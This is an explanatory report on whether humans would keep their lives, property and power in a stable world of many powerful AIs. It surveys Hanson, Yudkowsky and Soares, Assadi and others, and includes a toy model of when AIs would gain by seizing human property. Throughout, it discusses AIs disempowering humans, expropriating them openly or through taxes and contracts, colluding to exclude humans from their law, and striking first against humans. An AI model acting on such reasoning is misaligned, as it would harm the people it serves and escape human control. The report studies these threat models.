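# Would Humans Survive in a Stable World of Many Powerful AIs?

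## What is the question, and what does each answer claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to surpass humans at nearly everything. Most writing about the dangers of this concerns a single AI that takes over the world. A smaller literature, by economists, philosophers, lawyers and many bloggers, concerns a world in which several AIs hold great power and none can defeat all the others. These writers disagree about what would happen to humans in that world. Humans might live off property they already own, sell something that AIs want, survive because no AI has a reason to bother them, or die as a side effect of AI industry or AI wars.

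### One ruler or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called the first kind of world a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can put down any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It can also contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

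So the number of AIs does not settle which kind of world one is in. A million AIs bound by a treaty that none can break form a singleton. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also treats any number of copies that work toward the same end as one AI.

A multipolar order is a world in which several AIs, or groups of AIs, hold great power and none can defeat all the others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) describes one version, a fairly steady balance in which different AIs compete over some things and cooperate on others. Here, "stable" means only that no member can take over. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) sets a stricter condition, that no AI can destroy or control any other, and that this lasts for a significant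 time, though not forever. That condition is unnecessary because a strong AI could destroy a weak one without ending the order, as long as it still could not defeat all the others.

Stability doesn't mean peace either. During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could take over the world, yet wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions of people. Bostrom's account suggests why one should expect trouble of this sort. On that account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, notably by avoiding arms races. A multipolar order has no agency at the top that could solve them.

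### Owners, sellers, bystanders and targets

In one possible future, a woman in 2100 has never had a job because AIs do all the work. She lives on rent from a field covered in solar panels and on dividends from AI-run companies. She is a protected owner, meaning someone whose property the powerful leave alone. Economists would also call her a rentier, because her income comes from property rather than wages. Guive Assadi, who has written the fullest recent defence of this outcome, describes 2100 in much the same way in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

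Her claim to the field is a property right, which means she may use the field, keep others off it and sell it, and others will respect or enforce her claim. The right depends mostly on that enforcement. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias with an absurd example, a law under which a few consortiums own every word in the language and charge people for speaking. No country has such a law, partly because nobody would enforce it.

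The usual answer to why AIs would enforce a human's claim to a field is that property rights are a focal point, an arrangement that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. For example, two friends who agree to meet at a large railway station but forget to say where might both go to the big clock, only because each expects the other to think of it. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that secure property works in the same way among AIs, and that if humans were excluded, each AI would wonder whether it might lose its property next. The obvious objection is that AIs could instead settle on a rule under which only AIs own things.

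A trading partner depends less on the restraint of the powerful, because it has something they will pay for. A cellist in Lisbon might play for AIs that want music made by a human and pay in food and electricity. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a legal route to such deals in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article. They argue that if AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue, humans and AIs could build up a history of small, mutually beneficial exchanges.

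According to the standard argument, humans would still have something to offer a party that is better at everything, because they would have a comparative advantage in some goods. To make those goods, they would give up less of other goods than the other party would. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 circuit boards or 20 songs, and a human can make one board or one song. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five boards for each song it makes, while the human gives up only one. If the human sells the AI a song for three boards, both end up two boards ahead.

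In the talk *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen relies on comparative advantage to predict that many jobs will still need humans. Salib and Goldstein were more guarded when they replied to a reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, calling it a key question whether humans can keep an absolute or comparative advantage in making some goods. A comparative advantage is easy to keep, since it exists whenever the two parties' cost ratios differ. But it doesn't guarantee that the goods humans make will sell at a high enough price to cover subsistence cost, which is the price of the food, land, energy and other goods that keep a human alive.

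A bystander is a party that the powerful neither need nor target, and it has no protection or customers. For example, AIs might build power stations on the coast near a fishing village. No AI buys the village's fish or wants its harbour. If the cooling water warms the bay and the fish die, the villagers go hungry, even though no one decided that they should. Wu's worst case ends similarly. Once AIs have no further use for humans, they do not care whether famine or disease wipes humans out.

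The hungry villagers have suffered collateral harm, meaning death or loss inflicted on a party that was not the target of the act. Both industry and war can cause it. In a war, one AI might cut the power line to a rival's computers and stop the village's water pumps, which run on the same line. Unlike the other fates, this one can befall anyone. The woman with the solar field and the cellist in Lisbon also need clean water, and they could lose it even if the AIs respect her title and like his music.

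Humans could also become deliberate targets. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to target each other. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib explains that either side might strike first because humans could shut the AIs down, the AIs could disempower the humans, and each side knows this.

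Whether humans are targets or bystanders affects what they could do to protect themselves. A target attacked out of fear may become safer by becoming harmless, but this can't help a bystander, who is harmless already. Hanson raised a related puzzle in 2008 when he asked whether a human who steps on an ant is waging total war. The ant might think so, even though the human may not have noticed it.

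Theft is a mixed case. Expropriation, which means taking property without consent or compensation, is deliberate, but its target is the property. An AI that seizes a solar field may have no interest in whether the field's owner lives.

### Staying alive, keeping property, keeping power

Participants in this debate often conflate the claims that humans would survive, that they would keep what they own, and that they would go on governing. A retired teacher in Ohio, for example, has a house, a pension fund and a vote. In one future, AIs run the economy, the courts and, in practice, the government. She still has her house and receives her pension every month, but no election she votes in changes anything important. She has kept her life and property but lost her share of political power. In another future, an AI also takes her house and pension fund, clears the street for a data centre, and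 moves her to a small flat where machines deliver her meals. She is still alive, but she has lost both her property and her political power.

History has examples of the first kind. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and up to 1948.

Some writers keep these claims separate. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander lists "AI kills all humans" and "property relations lose all meaning" as separate ways a forecast about future wealth could fail. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats whether humans would keep control, survive and keep their property as three separate questions.

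Losing power and most property is a different outcome from dying out. Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It, describe a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, while humans do the work. They predict that the mice would soon have little or no real power. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the mice would die and whether they might keep a small part of the city. Hanson thought in 2008 that humans who no longer produced anything would receive a tiny fraction of future income, and that the world would be so rich that this would be plenty to survive on. He may be right even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the mice.

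Inferences in the other direction need the same care. If humans keep their property, that is some evidence that they can feed themselves, but only weak evidence that they would survive a war between AIs.

### From 2008 to 2026

The question began as a side issue in a long argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how AI would arrive, held in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself so quickly that it could take over the world. He illustrated its choice with made-up units of value, giving 10 to sharing technology and trading and 1,000 to taking over the universe. An AI with no concern for humans would choose the 1,000. Hanson expected gradual, competitive progress by many parties, in which case no one would be able to take over. He predicted that future agents would enforce limited property rights, to things like land and sunlight,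 to keep the peace among themselves, and that humans would benefit too. A year later, on the same blog, Hanson compared humans to someone choosing a country to retire in, who should care more about its laws than about its people's values.

Yudkowsky found little comfort in the idea of many powers. He replied in 2008 that if any of them could attack any other, they would spend vast resources on defence and deterrence and waste much of the universe in a race to grab it.

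Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to the subject. The reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 17* set out its main economic scenario, in which cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly in a world with little regulation and strong protection of property. Wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a human needs to live. All income goes to capital, and humans who own capital become very rich. Because the scenario assumes strong protection of property, it shows what follows if AIs respect human ownership but gives no reason to think that they would.

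People argued over that gap in 2025 and 2026. On 29 December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can fully replace labour, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and that without heavy taxation almost everything will end up with those who were richest at the start, or their heirs. They were worried about inequality among humans. Mowshowitz replied within days, quoting Yudkowsky and others who objected to the premise that human property would last at all. Assadi's essay, from the same weeks, argues for that premise.

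### What the question takes for granted

Three assumptions define the question, and each is open to doubt. One is that AIs become far more capable than humans. By late 2026, AI agents, alone or in large teams, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They were still less reliable on open-ended work and legally owned no property.

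The question also assumes that there are several such AIs and that none takes over. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to say whether one AI would come to dominate. In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Assadi is more confident that power will stay divided, and gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which rapid self-improvement on existing chips could let one AI overtake everyone else. If Bostrom is right, a multipolar order may be temporary, though it could last a long time.

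The last assumption is that most of these AIs have no special concern for humans, which does not make them hostile. The standard example is an AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. It has nothing against the woman with the solar field, but it would turn her field into paperclips if it could do so with little effort or risk. Assadi claims that it could not in a world with many AIs, because a revolt would be risky. The AI might do better to get a job, invest its wages and buy the paperclips.

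## Why would AIs respect human property, and could they agree to stop?

The AI that takes a job and buys its paperclips acts out of self-interest rather than kindness. Hanson's 2009 blog post "Prefer Law to Values", which Assadi recommends alongside his own essay, makes a general case for relying on such self-interest. It compares humans to someone choosing a country to retire in. The comparison begins with an ordinary emigrant, who would ask whether she could find work in a country, what things cost there and how safe she would be from robbers.

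Hanson applied the comparison to two periods. Until machines are vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be as capable as possible, because capable partners are worth more, provided that both sides accept the same way of settling disputes. Once machines are vastly more capable, humans will have little work to offer and, like the retiree, will mainly need their hosts to respect their property. Machines will want to keep the peace among themselves, and if they do so with the same law that they apply to humans, it matters little what else they value.

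This argument depends largely on humans and machines sharing the same law. A country can have excellent courts for its citizens and none for foreigners. Hanson treated a shared law as something people should try to create and preserve, but he did not explain why machines would keep one law for everybody once they could easily have two. Assadi has tried to explain this.

### The fear of being next

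In the AXRP interview, Assadi says property has two functions. It saves people from repeatedly deciding who uses what, so a homeowner doesn't have to look for an empty house every night. It also rewards effort, since a restaurant owner who keeps the profits has a reason to clean the floors. Neither function depends on human feelings. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers often have little respect for property, and a good hunter who won't share his kill faces ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes an ambush. If strong property rights come from the needs of large economies and not from human nature, AIs that run a large economy would need them too.

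This explains why AIs would want property rights among themselves. To explain why they would extend those rights to humans, Assadi uses the example of Alaska. He puts the state's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would win the civil war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks fellow feeling is part of the reason they don't, but the larger part is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing.

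Assadi cites Soviet Russia as evidence. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

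These figures can't show how much damage expropriation did by itself. Russia had just been through a world war and was fighting a civil war, as Assadi acknowledges. Lenin brought back private trade in 1921 and output recovered, but by then the civil war was ending too.

A bigger problem is that the Bolsheviks robbed the people who grew the food and ran the factories. The humans in Assadi's picture of 2100 do neither, and are more like Japan's absentee landlords, who lived on rent. After the Second World War the Japanese government, under American occupation, made these landlords sell their land at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless, and passed it on to the tenants who farmed it. Japan's economy then grew very fast, so manufacturers evidently did not conclude that the government would take their factories too.

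Assadi's own proposal would take property in this way. He wants AIs to own property and earn wages, so humans would stop owning AIs, and he compares this to the end of slavery. He doesn't expect it to make anyone's house or shares less secure. So he seems to accept that a society can abolish one kind of ownership and keep the rest, as long as everybody can see which kind is being abolished.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, made a version of this point. He argued that property rights are useful because agents need them to do useful work, and asked why the system should include humans if they do none. Filan said the Alaskan example doesn't help because he and an Alaskan are in similar positions, while an AI that does all the important work and an idle human are not. AIs could adopt a simple rule that only those who produce something keep their property.

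Assadi replies that some AIs would have a selfish reason to protect human property. Suppose that humans are the least capable group, followed by A-type AIs, then B-type, then C-type, and that the three types of AI divide the work among themselves. If they take everything from humans for being useless, the A-type AIs can expect the same treatment when they become useless too, with savings but no work that anyone wants. They therefore have a reason to oppose such seizures now, while the other AIs still need them. The B-type AIs can expect to be in the same position later.

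The chain depends on continued AI progress. Filan suggested there might be a best possible AI, which would never become obsolete and so would have nothing to fear. Assadi answered that what counts as useful depends partly on fashion and on how companies organise themselves, which would keep changing even after engineering had reached its limits. He also said that the best AIs might still need the others. Filan supposed that the best AIs made up 60 per cent of the workforce and lesser AIs the other 40 per cent. Assadi said that if robbing humans frightened the lesser AIs, they might strike or ask for higher wages.

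As Filan noted, the best AIs could kill lesser AIs and run copies of themselves on the victims' computers. No human conqueror has had that option. Assadi thought that the victims might wreck their computers first. He also thought that small, cheap models would always suit some repetitive jobs, so the killers would just have to replace any they had killed. Both agreed that it is an open question whether AIs could protect computers well enough to prevent sabotage.

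Assadi's argument also runs into difficulty if AIs can foresee roughly when progress will end. The last generation has no successors to fear, so it can rob the generation before it. That generation expects to be robbed whatever it does, so it gains nothing by setting a good example, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to humans. The argument therefore requires the end to be distant or unpredictable. It may well be, but a belief among AIs that the end was near could have the same effect even if it was wrong.

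### How much fear would it take?

Neither Assadi nor Filan puts numbers on this trade-off. The following toy calculation is original to this report.

Suppose that humans own a share *h* of the world's wealth and that *N* equally rich AIs own the rest. Set total wealth at 1, so that each AI has (1 − *h*)/*N*. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each has 1/*N*. But the seizure sets a precedent, and because of it each AI later loses everything with probability *p*. Its expected wealth after the seizure is (1 − *p*)/*N*. Seizure pays if

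(1 − *p*)/*N* > (1 − *h*)/*N*, which simplifies to *p* < *h*.

If humans own 10 per cent of everything, robbing them is worth the risk for each AI as long as it adds less than 10 percentage points to that AI's chance of ruin, however many AIs there are.

Now suppose that the seizure also destroys a fraction *d* of all wealth, through fighting, sabotage or lost investment. Each AI then expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/*N*, and seizure pays only if

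*p* < 1 − (1 − *h*)/(1 − *d*).

With *h* at 10 per cent and *d* at 5 per cent, the threshold is 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. If *d* is at least as large as *h*, seizure never leaves the AIs better off. The table gives the highest added risk of ruin at which the AIs would break even.

| Human share of wealth | Nothing destroyed | 1% of wealth destroyed | 5% of wealth destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
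| 90% | 90% | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 2% | 1.0% | never pays |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | never pays | never pays |

On these assumptions, humans are safer if they own a smaller share of the property. Alaska's $1 trillion is less than 1 per cent of American wealth, so even a slight fear of being next would deter others from seizing it. Humans who owned 90 per cent of a world run by AIs would be in far more danger, because the AIs would accept almost any risk to seize that much. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about the city where mice own most of the property. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, by earning wages and investing them. If he is right, the dangerous time is early on, when AIs are strong enough to seize property and humans still own a great deal of it.

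The calculation leaves out several things, some of which change the answer. It treats an AI's loss as a loss to AIs in general. If the other AIs shared out whatever the victim had owned, the average AI would lose nothing, since it would be as likely to gain from the next robbery as to suffer from it. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would then rob humans whenever *d* was smaller than *h*. So the argument from precedent needs a further assumption, such as that newcomers carry off the property, as in Assadi's chain of obsolescence, or that AIs dislike risk. For example, if an AI values its wealth by the square root, so that four times the wealth is only twice as good, the threshold for a 10 per cent human share falls from 10 per cent to about 5.1 per cent even when nothing is destroyed.

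It also assumes that the AIs act together and split the proceeds. An AI that stole alone would gain much more. Among 100 equal AIs, with humans owning 1 per cent, an AI that took the whole human share would double its wealth, so the theft would raise its expected wealth at any risk of ruin up to about 50 per cent. Filan had a similar worry. Suppose that no AI has good reason to rob humans, but each has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so anyway, and one robbery makes the next more likely. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one robs humans is about 39 per cent, and with 500 it is about 92 per cent. Assadi replied that AIs might police one another, because a theft by one would endanger the system for all.

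Most importantly, the calculation takes *p* as given. Assadi thinks robbing humans would make every AI feel noticeably less safe, while his opponents think it would hardly make any difference to the AIs.

### Could AIs draw the line at humans?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours without being inconsistent, just as a farmer's neighbours don't start locking up their silver because he takes eggs from a hen. Two AIs could agree on what each of them owns and promise not to touch the other's things without a deal. If humans could not put up much of a fight, the AIs would have no need to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, and both would be better off leaving that out.

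A blunter version of the argument is that if a property right is worth only as much as its enforcement, AIs that replace humans as the strongest party can disregard existing claims and decide who owns what.

Assadi considers rival focal points that AIs might adopt, such as property rights for AIs alone or only for AIs with superhuman skill at coordination. His argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to one of these. So the disagreement is about how easily AIs could switch and how safe they would feel afterward.

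Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could easily agree to stop respecting human property. AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or redesign themselves so that others could verify it. Two AIs might also build a third that both trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't take part in such deals, because they could neither design a trustworthy mind nor tell a fair proposal from one that would cheat them. An AI with these tools wouldn't need to guess how a partner would treat it from how that partner treated humans.

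Assadi answers that even fully rational parties face coordination problems. Bargaining theory identifies two obstacles. One is asymmetric information, when a party can't prove how strong it is without giving away its advantage. The other is the commitment problem, when a party can't guarantee that it will keep a deal later. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, he says, so reading another AI's mind might do little to solve these problems. If AIs built an enforcer together, one of them could hide a back door in it.

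He is probably right that mind-reading will be imperfect. But AIs wouldn't need perfect coordination, only enough insight into each other to trust a rule that protects AIs alone. A better reply, which he doesn't spell out, is that an AI can inspect its current partners but not the AIs that somebody will build in twenty years. It has reason to fear those later AIs because they may make it obsolete. To deal with them, today's AIs would have to control how their successors turn out. Yudkowsky and Soares think a jointly built successor could do this. Humans have been trying to solve the same problem with AI, so far with imperfect methods.

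Filan raised pigs as an objection, questioning whether fear of setting a precedent restrains anyone in practice. Pigs cannot understand company law, but they do seem to want not to die. Humans could spare pigs for fear that more capable AIs might one day follow their example and kill humans, but few do. Assadi gave several answers in the AXRP interview. Pigs do not take part in any system of mutual restraint, and wild ones sometimes kill people. Pigs are also unusually good food for humans, whereas human bodies contain very little matter that an AI might want. And most people have never considered that something more capable might come after them, while AIs will have known this from the start.

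Only the last answer is about precedent, and Filan had some evidence against it. The people who work on AI risk have all thought about more capable successors, yet he estimated that vegetarians are still not a majority among them, though more common than in the general population. Assadi said, apparently half in earnest, that the argument might be a reason to become vegetarian again.

Still, the two cases differ in a way that helps Assadi. Nobody who now trades with humans will stop because humans eat pork. In his scenario, the A-type AIs are watching, and they can withhold work that the other AIs still want. The precedent has force because the AIs it frightens have something to bargain with. Humans would therefore depend on a middle group of AIs that were useful to the others but worried about their own position.

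Assadi's other defence is that parties of very different ability already live under one law. A man who sells ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, and perhaps ten years of lessons would not be enough to teach him. Amazon doesn't take his cart. One need only understand the level of commerce one takes part in, Assadi says, provided that both parties grew up in the same system of property rights. (He thinks that humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer at all.)

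But Amazon doesn't run the police. If it tried to take the cart, the man could go to a court that Amazon does not control, in a country where he can vote. So a weak owner can be safe beside a much more sophisticated one when a third party protects both. In a multipolar order, that third party would be other AIs, and it is disputed whether they would protect humans.

The proviso about growing up in one system matters more to Assadi's case. AIs are far better than any human at some tasks and worse than most humans at others, and he expects this to keep AIs and humans working together for a long time. During that time AIs would open accounts, sign contracts and build up savings under human law, so they would be "stuck with" the system they had inherited when human labour finally lost its value. By then there would be no obvious moment to switch systems and no clear line between AIs and humans.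 Many organisations would include both. Some humans might exist as digital emulations, which Filan said he would still count as human, and some might have upgraded themselves to stay employable. A rule such as "only AIs may own things" is a weaker focal point if people can't agree on who is an AI.

AIs could, however, take most human property without breaking any rule. A parliament that answered to AIs might tax land so heavily that only owners with an income from work could afford to keep it. Or an AI might offer contracts that humans were not clever enough to refuse. The woman with the solar field would lose it through a tax bill or her own signature, and other owners' titles would seem as secure as before. More capable AIs could use the same methods against less capable ones, which gives the less capable AIs some reason to object. But a tax that ruins owners without jobs does not threaten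 an AI that has a job, unless it expects to lose that job. The argument from precedent applies best to open robbery, but humans might lose their property legally instead.

### What conquerors took

Humans have often drawn such lines between groups of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that people began to respect the property of other cultures only recently. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, and the Spanish, who had better weapons, took it. Assadi thinks this history is less alarming than it sounds, at least as a guide to what a calculating AI would do. He says conquerors seldom took everything, and when they did, they often lost more than they gained. Four of his cases are worth checking.

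He says that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, since it was easier to rule through people everyone already obeyed, and that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. Both claims are sound. Descendants of Moctezuma still hold a Spanish title, and Tlaxcala had been Spain's ally. But most people in central Mexico were neither nobles nor allies, and they owed tribute and forced labour. The elite kept its rank and some of its property, while epidemics killed most of the population over the following century. The Spanish did not intend this side effect of the conquest, which deprived them of workers.

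The rulers of Hyderabad were among the Indian royal houses that kept their lands until 1948, when independent India annexed the state. Princes like these governed around two-fifths of the subcontinent's area for the British. They collected taxes and kept order, so they are poor examples of owners who do nothing useful. In the 1840s and 1850s, the East India Company had annexed several states, including Jhansi and Awadh, and resentment at this helped to bring on the rebellion of 1857. The British then promised to stop annexing states. The episode is a good example of what Assadi describes, because other princes had soldiers and wondered who would be next.

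India's history after independence supports Assadi's argument less well. The new constitution guaranteed the former princes tax-free allowances in return for giving up their states. By 1971 the princes had nothing left to offer, and parliament amended the constitution to stop the payments. The amendment resembles the one Assadi says Americans would never pass against Alaskans, although the princes lost only an income and kept their palaces.

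The Cherokees are the hardest case for Assadi. As he describes it, Thomas Jefferson's policy was to persuade Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to acquire the rest through partly forced sales. The Cherokees took up the farming and adopted a government modelled on that of the United States. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration drove the Cherokees out instead of stopping the settlers. Assadi calls this irrational because other tribes saw that American treaties were worthless and fought harder, which made the later wars more costly.

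That may be true, but it doesn't help humans much. The Cherokees had done what he recommends and joined the stronger party's system. In 1832 the US Supreme Court even ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the government still removed them in 1838, and thousands died. Georgia had given out the land to its white citizens by lottery, and they did not conclude that their own farms were at risk. Fear of being next did spread, but to other tribes, who were excluded in the same way. As the exclusion argument predicts, property among white Americans remained very secure while their government dispossessed one Native nation after another.

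Assadi blames the treaty's failure on Jackson's racism and the lack of police to keep settlers out. AIs might not share the racism, but a multipolar order would also have no authority at the top, which should worry anyone counting on one. Settlers who each wanted a farm could ruin a treaty that suited the country as a whole. Similarly, a single AI could gain from a theft that harmed AIs in general.

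Assadi concedes that Tasmania is the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out. The island's people had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had very simple technology. British settlers killed many of them in the early nineteenth century, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where the majority soon died. A present-day community descends partly from Tasmanian women who lived with seal hunters. Assadi notes that the gap in capability was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He also says the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but this is an overstatement. In the 1830s George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colony, travelled among the remaining bands and talked most of them into leaving. The settlers could negotiate, but they had little reason to offer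 good terms or to keep them.

These cases support only the claim that conquerors usually left people something when those people were useful or could make trouble. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though not just, would have taken around nine-tenths of the land. Assadi accepts this limit, and told AXRP that wars, revolutions and expropriations would continue, and that humans who fought AIs might end up with less than they were supposed to get but still with something. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs receive property rights, mostly because one AI or a tightly coordinated group might pull far ahead of everyone else. He thinks the risk might be twice as high without such rights. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories.

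### Can an AI own anything in 2026?

AIs currently have no savings of their own to lose. US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with rights and duties, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), so they cannot own property in their own names. Between 2022 and September 2026, lawmakers in 12 states introduced bills against AI personhood, and four states have enacted them.

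Idaho became the first state to deny AI legal personhood in 2022. Its statute, which *Idaho Legislation* reprints, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" and does not affect existing corporations. North Dakota followed in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported, and Utah in 2024. Tennessee is the latest state to do so. Its act, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists as Public Chapter 781 of April 2026, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

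Elsewhere the bills have made less progress. Recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would bar AIs from specific activities, including owning property, marrying and holding corporate office. But *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that Ohio would probably pass no AI regulation this year. Oklahoma's House approved an AI personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on it after 21 April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the bill's sponsor hopes to bring back some of his AI proposals. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a similar bill that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability,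 according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

Some of these lawmakers wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, some gave religious reasons, and others were mainly concerned about legal rights for rivers. Few were thinking about AIs rebelling. The Regulatory Review traces Washington's bill to a vote in the city of Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights, and notes that the bill covers AI along with weather and astronomical objects. None of the state laws has an expiry date. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, is challenging Utah's law in court.

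The laws have little immediate effect, because AIs had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers explains that they mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood later. But if Assadi is right, they increase the risk that AIs will unite against humans. He thinks that an AI with no legal standing has nothing to lose from a revolt, and that if the law treats all AIs alike as property, "AIs against humans" becomes an obvious way for them to form sides. He points to slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. A statute that separates all AIs from all humans also draws the line that AIs would need to exclude humans from their own law.

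There are also serious reasons for caution about giving AIs legal rights. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that almost any rights for AIs would put society on a slippery slope towards human disempowerment, and that the law should require human control over every AI system. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, accepts that a rogue AI could use legal rights to accumulate wealth and power. Assadi expects AIs to own most things eventually, but he is betting that rich AIs with a stake in the law are safer for humans than poor AIs without one. That is plausible if many AIs share the wealth, but much less so if one AI gets most of it.

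AIs may get around the bans through companies, which are legal persons. The four statutes leave open whether a company could have no humans running it, and Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that a single AI agent would run by itself. But an AI that manages a business for human shareholders doesn't own it. The AI would lose nothing of its own if shareholders everywhere lost their shares, so it doesn't have the kind of stake Assadi's argument needs. It would have one only if it could keep and spend the profits.

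## Could humans live off investments as retirees do?

Human shareholders might be unable to afford food even if AIs respected property, courts honoured every title, and companies run by AIs paid them dividends.

Hanson thought humans could live off investments. The retiree in *Prefer Law To Values* looks for low prices as well as respect for her property. Hanson said little about prices, except that in a vast and rich universe, human "retirement income" should buy a "comfortable if not central place" to watch from.

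Patel instead compares humans to retirees who live on other people's taxes. He estimates that roughly 20 per cent of the income of an American with a six-figure salary goes to old people. That is plausible, since payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare alone take 15.3 per cent of most wages, counting the employer's half. Few of these workers would choose to give a fifth of their pay to a millionaire pensioner. They pay because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse, though they might leave if the rate were 99 per cent. Patel thinks AIs could likewise support humans without loving them, because the alternatives would be worse for the AIs.

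### What protects a pensioner?

A retired nurse in Florida has several protections. She votes, as most people her age do. She can sue her bank if it cheats her. Her son would take her in if she ran out of money. The workers whose taxes pay for her hospital care expect to need the same care one day. And her pension fund owns part of the warehouses and lorries that younger people use to earn a living.

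Humans would have no AI equivalent of a son who looks out for his retired parents, because most AIs in this scenario have no special concern for humans. How well courts protected humans' investments would depend on the AIs that enforced the courts' judgments.

Votes would help only while elections decided what the state did. Hanson, writing about immigration, said that people in a democracy might worry about newcomers voting to overturn the law under which they prosper. An AI with a vote could make a million copies of itself before the next election, each with a vote. Letting only humans vote might not be enough either. Some writers expect gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose their influence without any AI seizing power, because companies, governments and cultures no longer need them. Patel had pointed out that institutions designed in the 1780s now govern Apple. The reply from this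 side was that the US government still needs humans, who do most of the economy's work, that a state will go on taxing AIs for the benefit of humans only if humans keep a strong hold on it, and that groups which lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power.

A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that states answer to people because people do the state's thinking, serve in its army and police, and can revolt or vote. If AIs did the thinking and the policing, and could spot a revolt before it began, people would have only their votes. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are useless for production might keep a say because they could still cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. The reader replies that viruses kill people but do little to a state that runs on machines. That seems right, and such a state would also have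 a reason to want fewer dangerous people around.

Young workers have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to retire themselves. AIs will never become human retirees, but they might have a similar reason. On the website of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson describes an economy of "ems", computer emulations of human brains, in which all humans must retire but collectively get richer fast. Ems also retire, to run at a slower speed, after a career that feels to them like perhaps a century. They would then share humans' interest in safe pensions, much as Assadi's obsolete AIs would. But Hanson adds that this era might last only a year or two, and that he doesn't know what comes next.

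*Chalmers Reply #2* proposes that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. It argues that enforcing such contracts would be far easier than proving that every future AI will have good values. A retired generation would still need someone to enforce the contracts.

The savings that workers need do protect them at first. Patel notes that humans will start out with nearly all the computing power and capital, and that AIs would grow faster by leasing car factories and power contracts from humans than by building their own civilisation in the desert. This protection weakens as AIs build their own factories.

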